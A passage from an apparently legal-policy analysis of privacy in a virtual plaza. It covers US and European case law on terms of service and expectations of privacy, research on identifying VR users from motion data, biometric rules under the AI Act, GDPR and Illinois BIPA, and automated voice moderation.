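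Other courts have reached the opposite conclusion. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the police need a warrant to read someone's email, even though the provider's terms let it access subscribers' information to run and protect its service. The court noted that phone companies had a similar right to listen in when the Supreme Court protected phone calls in *Katz v. United States* (1967), and that hotel guests don't lose their privacy because a maid may come in. It added that a broad enough agreement might defeat the expectation of privacy, though it doubted this would happen often.

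*United States v. DiTomasso* (2014) shows how odd the results can be. AOL and Omegle, a chat service, had each scanned a man's messages and found child abuse images. Judge Scheindlin held that neither company's terms ended his expectation of privacy. But AOL's terms made it clear that the company would actively help the police, so she treated using AOL as consent to a police search. Omegle's terms mentioned law enforcement only in passing, so using Omegle was not consent. On this reasoning, users have fewer rights against the police if their operator has warned them honestly. (The appeals court later decided the case on the ground that Omegle was a private actor.)

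### Byrd's rental car and Kerr's argument

Kerr's best authority is a case in which police stopped and searched a rental car driven by Terrence Byrd and found 49 bricks of heroin. A woman named Reed had rented the car, and Byrd wasn't on the rental agreement, which stated in capital letters that letting an unauthorised driver use the car was a violation. The lower courts held that he therefore had no expectation of privacy in it.

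The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously in 2018, holding that a driver who lawfully possesses a rental car doesn't lose an otherwise reasonable expectation of privacy merely because the agreement doesn't list him (SCOTUSblog, *Byrd v. United States*, 2018). Justice Kennedy pointed out that rental contracts also forbid driving on unpaved roads or while holding a phone, and few people would claim that a driver who does so loses his privacy in the car. Such clauses allocate risk between the company and the customer. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Byrd's possession was lawful.

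Kerr applies the same reasoning to online accounts. Fourth Amendment rights protect people against the government, while terms of service govern the relationship between a company and its customers. He imagines two law students who share a flat and freely enter each other's rooms. They put this arrangement into a legal document, each waiving any expectation of privacy against the other. The document doesn't affect whether the police need a warrant.

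Cases about tenants support him. In *United States v. Washington* (2009), the government argued that a man staying in his uncle's flat had no expectation of privacy there because his stay broke the lease and the rent was unpaid. The Sixth Circuit replied that on this view millions of people who pay late would lose constitutional protection. In *United States v. Thomas* (2023), a drug dealer who had rented a flat under a false name still had an expectation of privacy in it, because the landlord hadn't evicted him. But a hotel guest named Cunag lost his expectation of privacy once the hotel discovered he had paid with a dead woman's credit card and locked him out, even though he got back into the room.

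The same distinction would apply in a virtual world. A player who gives a false birth date breaks the rules but still has an account, like the tenant with the false name. A banned player who gets back into the old account looks more like Cunag. Kerr leaves open whether suspending an account ends the user's expectation of privacy.

Kerr also explains how so many courts reached the opposite view. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), a case about a doctor's office at a state hospital, four justices reasoned that a public employer's policies can reduce its employees' expectation of privacy. That makes some sense when the employer is the government, since the Fourth Amendment restrains the employer itself. Later courts applied the rule to private companies without noticing the difference. *Adkinson* relied on a case about inspections in a state university's dormitory. If a city rents a hall in the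 virtual world for its staff, the city's notice about monitoring may therefore count for more than the operator's.

Kerr's argument has two limits for the people in the plaza. First, he accepts that sharing a space with the general public ends the expectation of privacy, though sharing it with a flatmate or a landlord does not. His argument stops the terms of service from removing protection for a conversation in a private instance, but it does little for the woman on the bench. It removes one reason to deny the friends protection, but the presence of bystanders is a bigger obstacle, and it remains. Second, he thinks the terms might matter for records about communications, such as who logged in where. The government may get these without a warrant if the user knowingly disclosed them to the company, and a clear clause in the terms could be some evidence that the user did.

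Although adults can consent to police searches, Kerr argues that accepting an operator's terms doesn't give the police permission to do anything, and that few people read the terms and fewer understand them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, had 543 students sign up for a fictitious social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on its terms of service, and 98 per cent missed clauses allowing the network to share their data with the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

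Kerr's argument has started to influence judges. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit held that Google's terms, under which it "may" review users' content, did not end a user's expectation of privacy against the government. As Kerr reported on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the judges quoted his article and thought it might well be right, but declined to adopt a general rule. An operator that tells users in its terms that it *will* record everything could still argue that its case is different.

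In *Chatrie* (2026), the Supreme Court gave little weight to the prompts that had led people to switch on location tracking. NC Criminal Law interprets the ruling to mean that people can't give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms. The majority addressed phone location data, though, so a prosecutor would argue that the ruling doesn't cover transcripts of a virtual plaza.

Terms of service might also help users, as Brent Skorup argues in a Harvard Law Review piece, *Tech Companies' Terms of Service Agreements Could Bring New Vitality to the Fourth Amendment*. Justice Gorsuch relied on Google's terms in this way in his property approach in *Chatrie*, comparing Google to a valet who has your car keys or a neighbour looking after your dog. But an operator could delete the helpful clauses, and the circularity that Kerr keeps out of the privacy test would then return through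 property law.

### Notice in Europe

In Europe, anyone who monitors people must tell them, but notice alone doesn't make the monitoring lawful. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

Bogdan Bărbulescu worked in sales for a private company, which told him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company banned all personal use of its equipment, and he had signed the rules. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for nine days. He said he had used the account only for work. The company then showed him a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and later dismissed him.

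The Romanian courts upheld Bărbulescu's dismissal, but the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life and correspondence by eleven votes to six, according to its press release (2017). The judges thought it open to question whether the company's ban had left him any reasonable expectation of privacy, but they didn't need to decide, because they treat such an expectation as significant but not conclusive. They held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The dissenting judges, Raimondi, Dedov and colleagues (2017), in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, agreed that the right applied, some with hesitation, although they found it difficult to see how he could have expected privacy. All seventeen judges therefore accepted that the right can apply without the expectation, which removes much of the circularity problem.

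Because the employer was private, the complaint was that Romania had failed to protect him. The European Court of Human Rights listed what national courts should consider in such cases:

- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring in advance;
- how much it monitored, and whether it read the messages or only logged their traffic;
- whether it had good reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
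- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result;
- what safeguards the employee had.

Bărbulescu knew about the ban on personal use, but apparently nobody had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go or that the company might read his messages. Notice of the ban didn't count as notice of either. Likewise, an operator that bans harassment in its terms has not, by doing so, told users that it transcribes their conversations.

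In Bărbulescu v. Romania, the government argued that the employee could have marked his messages as private, while admitting that Yahoo Messenger had no way to do so. France, which intervened in the case, described its own rule that messages on an employer's equipment count as professional unless the employee clearly labels them personal. That rule works only if the software lets users label messages, so an operator that offers no private setting shouldn't be able to argue that users failed to choose one.

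The ruling would help the paid host who greets visitors in the plaza more than the woman on the bench, because the judges stressed that employees are legally subordinate to their employers. An operator would reply that its users can leave. The judges also gave national authorities wide discretion. But the GDPR's rules on transparency and lawful basis give users in Europe similar protections. In *Dunkins*, by contrast, the student's claim failed because of the notice.

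### Contextual integrity

If announcements can't settle what people may reasonably expect, courts and regulators need another way to describe what goes wrong when software listens to a conversation that strangers could hear anyway. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed one in 2004 and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2009). She argues that people share information in particular settings, such as a doctor's surgery or a friendship, and that each setting has norms about where the information may go, so it is never simply public or private. Privacy, which she calls contextual integrity, means that information flows in line with those norms.

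To apply the theory, you first describe a new flow of information using five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle". This principle is the rule governing the flow, such as confidentiality or a legal duty to report. You then compare the flow with the settled norms of the setting. A change in any of the five elements counts as a provisional violation. Finally, you ask whether the interests at stake and the purposes of the setting justify the change.

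Suppose one of the friends says she will vote for the strike but is scared of losing her sick pay, and five avatars are near enough to hear.

| Element | Heard by five avatars | Transcribed, scored and stored |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The speaker | The operator's software, which captures her voice |
| Recipient | Five people nearby | The operator, its contractors and whoever later obtains the file |
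| Subject | The speaker, as an avatar with an invented name | The speaker, linked to her account |
| Type of information | A passing remark | Searchable text with a time, a place and a score |
| Transmission rule | People who happen to be there may hear it and repeat it | Software collects everything and keeps it as long as the operator likes |

Only the words of the remark are the same in both columns. Courts following *Katz* and later cases tend to ask whether she exposed the remark, and she did, to five people. Under Nissenbaum's approach, that exposure settles the first column but leaves the second open.

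The operator may still be able to justify the second flow. People who visit the plaza want to talk without abuse, and software that scores speech for threats serves that purpose. Keeping the harmless remarks serves it much less, so an operator that deleted whatever its software didn't flag would have a far better case. Letting the speaker's employer search for "strike" would be unrelated to that purpose.

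The method is hard to apply to a virtual plaza, which has few settled norms, and the answer may depend on whether you compare the plaza to a street, a game or a phone call. Relying on settled norms may also be circular, since ten years of universal transcription would presumably make transcription the norm. Nissenbaum's final step is meant to address this by allowing people to criticise settled practices as well as new ones, but it requires a moral judgment on which reasonable judges could disagree. US courts have not adopted the theory as a test, though the nine factors in Canada's *Jarvis* case overlap with much of it.

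### What users expect

*"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018), the best-known early study of public posts, reports a survey of a few hundred Twitter users. Roughly two thirds hadn't known that researchers sometimes used public tweets, and a similar share thought researchers shouldn't do so without permission. Respondents were more comfortable if a study analysed their tweet along with millions of others, and less comfortable if they had since deleted it. Twitter's privacy policy already covered such use, so the survey is decent evidence that putting a practice in the terms doesn't make users expect it.

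More recent studies of virtual reality find similar gaps in users' knowledge. In *Privacy in Immersive Extended Reality* (2024), Hadan and colleagues surveyed 464 users of virtual and augmented reality about 18 scenarios. Users' concern depended on the type of data and how sensitive it seemed to them. Many had little idea that headset sensors can pick up involuntary signs of emotion, which limited what they did to protect themselves. In *"What Are They Gonna Do with My Data?"* (2025), Abhinaya and colleagues interviewed 20 users, who had quite different ideas of what headsets collect and why. They worried about companies, other users and the devices themselves, so some avoided certain interactions.

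Schulenberg and colleagues (2023) interviewed 39 users of social virtual reality, who saw both opportunities and limitations in using AI against harassment. Fiani and colleagues (2024) asked 16 experts, 8 guardians and 13 children about automated moderators that appear as characters in the virtual world. A visible moderator also serves as notice of monitoring, and is probably better notice than a clause in the terms of service.

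These studies are indirect evidence for our plaza, because none was designed to measure whether visitors expect an operator to transcribe and keep what they say near a bench. Samples of 20 or 39 interviews can show which worries exist but not how common they are, and people who agree to discuss privacy with researchers may care about it more than most.

The legal effect of this lack of awareness is also unclear. A judge could reason that someone who has never thought about movement data can't have an actual expectation of privacy in it, and so fails the first part of the *Katz* test. Another could reason that nobody "knowingly exposes" data they don't know the headset records. The second reading is closer to the Supreme Court's approach in *Chatrie*, where Google's vague prompts counted against the government.

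### Should surveys count in court?

If the legal test depends on what society accepts as reasonable, surveying the public seems natural. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) found that few courts have embraced empirical research on privacy, but think it could improve judges' reasoning and make the results more legitimate. Survey findings can contradict doctrine sharply. Slobogin and Schumacher (1993) asked 217 people to rate the intrusiveness of 50 kinds of police investigation. Respondents rated looking through someone's bank records as quite intrusive, although the Supreme Court had held in *Miller* that it isn't a search.

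Judges' intuitions about privacy may also be unreliable. *Why Courts Fail to Protect Privacy*, a survey experiment with 1,200 respondents on 18 police practices, starts from the fact that American judges tend to be white, male, affluent and older than the population, while police disproportionately target younger people and minorities. Judges also usually know that the search found something, and few of them probably spend much time in virtual worlds.

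Gorsuch gave the main objection in *Chatrie*. He didn't know whether the *Katz* test depends on what people do expect or what they should expect, and thought the U.S. Supreme Court was the wrong body to answer either question because it isn't equipped to measure what most Americans think. The majority was also wary of a rule that depends on how many people use a feature. The government had suggested that the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent of Google's users had switched on location tracking. Justice Kagan asked what would happen if a feature became less popular, or was universal only within one age group, and how a police officer could know in advance which side of the threshold it fell on. A rule based on polling would raise the same questions.

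A poll can also leave unpopular people unprotected, and it could bring back the circularity problem if respondents have come to expect no privacy after years of surveillance. Kugler and Strahilevitz's results suggest that the second problem is smaller than many lawyers assumed, at least over two years.

Surveys seem most useful when a court's reasoning already depends on a claim about what people know. The Canadian regulators in the Cadillac Fairview case found that shoppers would not expect a mall map to measure their faces. They were surely right, but a survey could have tested that finding. A survey could also test an operator's claim that everybody knows it records the plaza. Whether the police should be able to read the transcripts is a different question, and Blackmun's reply to the imaginary television announcement applies to it whatever people say in a survey.

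## Biometric inference and the rules that apply wherever it happens

Most visitors to the plaza know that the operator could be listening, but far fewer know that software might infer who they are, or whether they are anxious, from how they hold their heads. Several laws regulate biometric inference whether or not the place is public or physical. Their effect depends partly on how much the software can infer.

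### From a recording to a name

A typical virtual reality system measures where the headset and two hand controllers are and which way they point, between 60 and 144 times a second, because it has to draw the scene from the right angle and move the avatar's arms. Some headsets also track the eyes, finger joints or facial muscles, and a microphone captures the voice. Someone who joins on a laptop supplies no head or hand measurements, but a webcam may capture their face.

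Game developers usually receive processed data, such as joint positions, rather than the camera images. Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026), in *VR ProfiLens*, note that this "abstracted" data may seem less sensitive than video. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion data and privacy, point out that anyone can also get motion data by filming an avatar and reconstructing its owner's movements from the footage, so an outside collector in our plaza would need only a free account.

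To identify people by their movements, researchers split a recording into short segments and describe each one with numbers called features, such as the headset's highest point in a one-second segment. They then train a model on segments from known people and test it on new segments.

The model may be a classifier, which picks the most likely person from those in its training data. Or it may be a similarity model, which learns to place recordings of the same person close together and recordings of different people far apart. An operator with a similarity model can enrol a new user by storing one reference and comparing later recordings with it. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) applied this method to movement, so that the model could recognise new users without retraining. Face and voice recognition generally work the same way.

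Inferring people's traits takes little more work than identifying them, because much the same software learns to guess ages or diagnoses when its training data is labeled with those instead of names.

### Recognising people by how they move

Miller, Herrera and colleagues recorded 511 people, most of them visitors to a technology museum, watching five 20-second videos in a headset and answering questions about them (*Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video*, 2020). The best model identified the right person 95% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The model relied most on the height of the headset, a rough guide to how tall someone is. When it had only head rotation, its accuracy fell to 19.5%.

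Each person's data came from one visit of at most half an hour, and everyone kept the headset on throughout. The model may have partly learned how people happened to be standing that day.

Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, answered that doubt with a far larger group. They used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. The players had uploaded the recordings to a public leaderboard so that others could check their scores. For each block, the researchers calculated 232 features covering the seconds before and after the cut and the block's position. They trained a model on five minutes of play per person and tested it on different sessions. It identified the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of play and 73.20% from ten seconds.

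Movement accounted for about 74% of what the model learned and fixed body measurements for about 23%, so a player who changed avatars would still be recognisable. Height and arm length alone could not have separated so many people.

But everyone in that study was playing the same game, and Nair and colleagues accept that some of their features may be peculiar to it. The model recognised players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, probably because practice had made their movements so regular, and people don't practise ordinary behaviour such as standing near a bench.

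Group discussion is closer to what happens in our plaza. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) covers 183 people who met in virtual classrooms over eight weeks. A model trained on the first six weeks and tested on two full sessions from the last two weeks identified people correctly 77.6% of the time. With about five minutes of test data, its accuracy was 49%. When the training and test data came from the same sessions, accuracy with about five minutes of test data rose to 72%, and it reached 100% when the researchers combined about five minutes from each of the eight sessions. Accuracy fell steadily as the gap between sessions grew from one week to seven, but slowly enough that the researchers still considered long-term identification plausible.

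Newer models depend less on body size. Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification*, compared eight kinds of model on 71 people who had played the shooting game Half-Life: Alyx on two days. Acceleration identified players better than position did. Acceleration doesn't reveal how tall a person is, so adjusting an avatar's height may not prevent identification.

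Following someone from one application to another is much harder. Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications*, studied two groups of 30 people, each of which played two games. Accuracy dropped to around 30% when they trained a model on one game and tested it on the other, though guessing would have given about 3%. Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, recorded 49 people in four games and a virtual conversation. Their models identified people accurately within one application but poorly across applications, and they rated the present threat to privacy "moderate at best". In the version published in 2026, they add that the risk will probably grow quickly as models get better at generalising.

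So a stranger with a file of Beat Saber recordings probably can't yet identify those players in our plaza. The operator is much better placed because it has hours of each person's movements in the plaza itself, and could use them to notice that a banned user has returned under another name.

### A thousand false matches and one true one

These accuracy figures come from closed-set tests, in which the person being identified is always in the stored set. In a real search, the person may not be there. Schach and colleagues point out that a classifier can never return "unknown", so the Beat Saber model would still match a stranger to one of its 55,541 names.

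Suppose the police have a recording of a suspect's voice and the operator compares it with stored voice references for one million users. The software declares a match whenever two voices are similar enough. Its vendor could fairly call it 99.9% accurate because its false match rate is 0.1%, which means it wrongly matches two different people once in every thousand comparisons.

If the suspect is one of the million users, about 1,000 of the other 999,999 will match even though they are innocent. If the software also finds the suspect, the police have about 1,001 names, only one of them correct. If the suspect never used the world, all of the roughly 1,000 names are wrong.

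| People searched | False match rate | Expected false matches | Chance that a given match is right, if the suspect is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |
| 55,541 | 0.1% | 56 | About 1 in 57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

Live scanning also multiplies false matches. If the software compares each of the 200 people in the plaza with a list of 1,000 wanted voices, it makes 200,000 comparisons and produces about 200 false matches, an average of one per person.

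The police can do better than this by raising the threshold for a match, though they will then miss more of the people they want. They can also check who was logged in at the right time, or look only at the closest few matches. The best face recognition software has false match rates far below 0.1%, but movement research is not at that stage. In the studies of defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, the number of candidates ranged from four to 56,082, with a median of 61. Little can be inferred about a search of a million people from a test on 61.

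### Guessing what people are like

There is less evidence on inferring traits than on recognising people. Of the 62 papers on attacks in the same review, 49 dealt with recognising people, eight with health and eight with demographics. An early study of traits, *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023), looked for personal attributes in the movements of existing Beat Saber players.

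Jarin and colleagues tested a wider range of sensors. They recorded the body movement, gaze, hands and facial expressions of twenty people as each used ten popular applications. The participants then filled in a survey about themselves, and the researchers used models to predict 29 of the answers. The scores combine how often a positive guess is right with how many of the true cases the model finds, and a perfect score is 100. From body movement, the models scored 65 to 94 for gender, 81 to 90 for stress, and 45 to 65 for introversion, depending on the application. Gaze was generally the least revealing.

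The researchers correctly always tested their models on people who were not in the training data, but with 20 participants, each round of testing involved only about four new people. If most of a small group describe themselves as organised, software that always guesses "organised" will score well. Age and sex plausibly affect height and movement in ways that would hold for other people, while a high score for predicting who is organised could easily be an accident of who took part. The study is decent evidence that headset data carries personal information, but weak evidence that an operator could reliably tell which visitors are stressed.

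An operator might use such software anyway, and a visitor wrongly labeled as unstable can lose as much as one labeled correctly.

### Hiding the signal

Researchers have tried to disguise movements at three points: before the sensors pick them up, for example with shoes that change how someone walks; between the headset and the applications; and in stored recordings. Only the first approach protects people against the maker of the headset. Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences, and three of them used this approach.

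Many of the tests were also too easy. In 26 papers the attacker didn't know the data had been altered, and only five papers reported results for both unsuspecting and informed attackers. Informed attackers do consistently better because they can train on disguised data or switch to a signal the defence left unchanged, such as head movement when only gaze is hidden.

A good disguise also makes it harder for friends to recognise each other, since they rely on movement too. *MoSign* (2026) proposes hiding a secret signal in an anonymous avatar's movements, so that a chosen contact can check who is behind it while everybody else sees ordinary motion. The tool would help the two friends at the edge of the plaza avoid an impostor, but they would still need the law to stop the headset maker or the operator from keeping the original data.

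### The AI Act's rules on inference

The EU AI Act defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". This wording, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, is broad enough to cover movement as well as faces. Unlike the ban on live identification by police, the Act's other biometric rules generally don't depend on a physical place, but they have other limits.

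Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. It applies to companies as well as police, and to images that people posted openly. But it covers only faces, and the European Commission's guidelines on banned practices state that scraping voice samples falls outside it. So a firm that sends automated accounts into the plaza to build a database of voices would not breach the ban, though the GDPR would still apply.

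Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce what race they are, whether they belong to a trade union, what they believe about politics, religion or philosophy, or anything about their sex life or sexual orientation. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses photographs people have uploaded to a social media platform, guesses their political orientation and sends them targeted political messages. The ban applies even though this example takes place entirely online, and it would apply equally in an open plaza and in an instance for invited friends.

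The ban would protect the woman on the bench if the operator's software tried to deduce from her voice or gestures that she belongs to a union, but not if it drew the same conclusion from a transcript of her speech, because words are not biometric data. Her words are also far more reliable evidence of union membership. The ban's list of traits leaves out health, age, mood and personality, so it does not cover most of the traits in the experiment with 20 people. The Act also excludes sorting that is a minor and technically necessary part of another service, such as a filter that measures a face to fit a virtual hat.

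For traits outside the ban, Article 50(3) requires anyone using an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it by the time the exposure begins. Systems that the law permits for detecting crime are exempt. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the year's amendments did not postpone it. An operator that estimates speakers' anger from their voices must therefore tell everyone in range, including people who have just arrived from another instance, but the Act doesn't require their agreement. The notice duty doesn't mention identification, so it doesn't cover software that only recognises people.

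The more demanding rules apply later. The Act classes remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and the inference of sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

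One of the delayed duties bears directly on the thousand false matches. Article 14(5) will generally forbid anyone to act on a remote identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national lawmakers who consider this disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities. Two officers can compare a pair of photographs, but it is hard to see how they would confirm that two charts of head movement belong to the same person.

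### The GDPR looks at the purpose

Article 9 of the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when a company processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, so the same recording can fall under Article 9 for one use and not for another. An operator that uses head movements to animate an avatar is processing personal data and needs a lawful basis. If it runs a recording of those movements through a model to find out whether the avatar belongs to a banned user, Article 9 applies as well, and the operator will usually need explicit consent or a specific law that allows the search.

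Trait inference can also trigger Article 9 in another way. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put public officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. It held that data which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation gets the same protection as data that states it directly. By that reasoning, software that infers an anxiety disorder from someone's movements produces health data, even if nobody uses the data to identify that person.

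In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the case about visits to dating apps and similar sites, the Court added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. An operator therefore can't defend its mood-reading software by arguing that it is inaccurate.

Even where Article 9 does not apply, a company can break the GDPR by analysing voices in secret. A Hungarian bank used software that scored customers' emotions on recorded phone calls and decided whom to call back first. In 2022 the national regulator fined it 250 million forints, roughly €650,000. The bank had breached ordinary duties, such as having a lawful basis and telling callers about the analysis, which would also apply in a virtual plaza.

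### Illinois and the closed list

The American law that operators fear most is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). It requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a biometric identifier. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, which adds up quickly in a class action. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs don't have to show any further harm, allowing a mother to sue the theme park company Six Flags for taking her teenage son's thumbprint without the required consent.

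BIPA applies based on the technique used, whether or not the place is public. Its list of biometric identifiers includes only retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, and headset data doesn't fit these categories well.

- Head and controller movements are not on the list. Height, the strongest single feature in the museum experiment, is among the physical descriptions that the statute expressly excludes.
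- Gaze direction is neither a retina nor an iris scan, although a headset that unlocks by scanning the iris would be covered.
- Finger tracking is arguable, because a camera that maps the joints of a hand may be scanning its geometry.
- Voice is covered once software makes a voiceprint. A plain recording is not enough.

A lawyer for the plaza's users could argue that a motion profile that identifies somebody as well as a fingerprint deserves the same treatment. That makes sense as policy, but a court would have to add an item to the statute's list of identifiers. The statute also covers information "based on" an identifier, but that doesn't help if the profile wasn't derived from one.

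Other American rules are wider. California's privacy statute includes gait patterns in its definition of biometric information and treats inferences about a person as personal information. It mostly gives people rights to see, delete and restrict the use of their data, without requiring consent first. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added biometric identifiers, including gait patterns, to its children's privacy rule. It dropped a proposal to cover data derived from a child's voice, gait or face, so the change applies more clearly to recognising a child than to guessing the child's mood.

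### Lawsuits over games, voices and meetings

In an early case about biometric data in games, two players of the basketball game NBA 2K15 sued its publisher, Take-Two, under BIPA after letting it scan their faces to create lifelike avatars. A federal appeals court in New York ended the case in 2017 because the players had not shown a concrete enough injury to sue in federal court. They had agreed to the scans, and the game had used them as the players wanted.

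The Ninth Circuit narrowed BIPA in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's software had turned his face into a string of numbers to compare it with users' faces. The court held that BIPA did not cover the numbers because they could not identify him. If other courts follow this ruling, an operator that measures a face only to guess a mood, and can't link the result to anyone, has a good defence. BIPA would then restrict recognition but not most trait inference.

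Voice claims have become more common as companies use AI to process speech. In 2022 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a customer's suit against McDonald's over an AI system that took drive-through orders, because the customer had plausibly alleged that it extracted voiceprints. In December 2025 a woman sued Fireflies.AI, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. She says it made a voiceprint of her to label who was speaking, although she had never signed up for the service. An operator that transcribes speech in our plaza has to separate overlapping speakers in much the same way, so it may be making voiceprints without meaning to identify anyone.

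Illinois courts apply BIPA only to events that happened primarily and substantially in Illinois, so its reach does depend on physical location. If the speaker at the bench logged in from Chicago and the friend standing beside her logged in from Indiana, she might be able to sue and the friend could not.

### Checking ages by face

Age checks have made face analysis a routine part of entering a virtual world. In January 2026, Roblox extended its age-check requirement for chat to users worldwide. Most users show their face to a camera, and software estimates their age and assigns them to an age group. Roblox says its contractor deletes the images afterwards. *Wired* soon reported that the software had put some children in adult groups and some adults in teenage ones.

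The US standards agency NIST tested six age estimation programs in 2024, and on good photographs the best was wrong by about three years on average. Error rates were almost always higher for women and girls. An error of three years rarely matters when telling a 15-year-old from a 40-year-old, but it matters a great deal when the question is whether someone is 17 or 18. Companies often add a margin, for example by asking anyone who looks under 25 for further proof. More adults then have to upload identity documents, which could be stolen. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, said that hackers had accessed a contractor's systems and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, supplied to appeal decisions about their age.

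Facial age estimation doesn't fit neatly into the legal categories. Software that guesses an age and stores nothing probably doesn't engage Article 9 of the GDPR, since it isn't trying to identify anybody. Under the AI Act it looks like biometric categorisation, so users must be told about it. In Illinois, a claimant would argue that the software scans the geometry of the face, and the company would cite *Zellmer*. The UK's Online Safety Act pushes services towards age checks, and Ofcom, which enforces it, accepts that facial estimation can be effective enough. The FTC was more hesitant, and in 2024 it turned down an application to use facial age estimation to verify that a consenting parent is an adult, but left the applicants free to reapply.

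### Should the law follow the inference?

Brittan Heller, an American lawyer who works on technology and human rights, argued in 2020 that biometric law focuses too much on identity. An immersive device can track what it shows you and measure how your body reacts, for example whether your pupils widen. Over time, this data reveals interests and feelings that you may not have put into words. Heller calls this information "biometric psychography" and thinks the law should protect it even though the company already knows who you are.

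Andrew McStay, a British scholar of emotion-reading technology, reaches a similar view by considering the opposite case, where the company doesn't know who you are. A system that measures a crowd's mood may identify nobody and so escape rules built around identification, yet it still treats people's feelings as material to collect. If Heller and McStay are right, it shouldn't matter whether the measuring happens in a shop, a bedroom or a virtual plaza.

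In 2019, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a workable "right to reasonable inferences". Under it, a company that wants to draw high-risk conclusions about people would first have to justify the data it uses, explain why the conclusion is relevant and show that the method is reliable. An operator would have trouble showing reliability if it relied on a study of 20 volunteers to support stress detection, or quoted a closed-set accuracy figure for an open search.

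This approach covers much that the place-based rules miss. It would protect the two whispering friends as well as the speaker, and would still protect them if they moved to a private instance. But nobody outside the company can see an inference, so the friends could not tell whether the operator had run one more model on movements it was already processing. Enforcement would depend on audits and leaks.

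A more basic objection is that being watched at a gathering is harmful in itself, whatever anyone concludes from the recording. Suppose the police used their fifty software-run avatars only to list the account names of everybody who listened to the talk about the strike. They would measure no voices, movements or faces, so none of the biometric rules would apply. They wouldn't need to infer that people were interested in the strike, because attending would already show it. Once word got round, a warehouse worker who was thinking of coming for the first time would probably stay away, and even a perfect law on inference wouldn't prevent that.

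## Automated moderation and when it counts as a government search

The police may not need their own avatars to find out who listened to a talk about a strike, because the operator's moderation agent already monitors everyone in the plaza and the operator can share what it finds. The US Constitution mostly leaves a company free to search its own service, while the police often need a warrant for the same search. Courts have therefore had to decide when a company's scan counts as a government search, and how much of the flagged material the police may then look at.

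### From a microphone to a police report

Suppose a man near the bench tells the speaker that he knows where she lives and will be waiting for her there. A typical moderation system would deal with him in six steps:

1. It captures the sound, either on the operator's servers or on a user's own device.
2. Speech recognition software transcribes it. Some systems skip this step and analyse the sound directly, which preserves the tone of voice.
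3. A model classifies the words, for example by giving them a score of 0.93 for "threat".
4. If the score is high enough, the system escalates the clip to a human moderator or to a slower and more capable model.
5. The operator, or the software acting alone, mutes him, removes him from the instance or bans him.
6. If the threat looks like a crime, the operator may report him to the police.

Companies differ most in how much they capture. When Meta, then called Facebook, was testing Horizon Worlds in 2020, it said the headset kept a rolling recording of the last few minutes of what its wearer saw and heard, and sent it to the company only if the wearer reported somebody. Meta also told users that trained safety staff could observe and record an area remotely, for instance when people there were muting and blocking each other. Horizon Worlds now also has software that automatically suppresses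 the voices of users who are disruptive or use foul language, according to *Trust and Safety in Social XR* (Redeker, Pfannenschmidt and colleagues, 2026).

Since 2023 Activision has used a program called ToxMod to monitor voice chat in its shooting game Call of Duty, without waiting for players to report abuse. ToxMod labels abuse by type and severity and sends it to Activision, which decides on the penalty. Players who object to the monitoring can switch off voice chat. In January 2024 Activision said it had penalised more than two million accounts for abusive voice chat, and that only about one player in five reported such behaviour.

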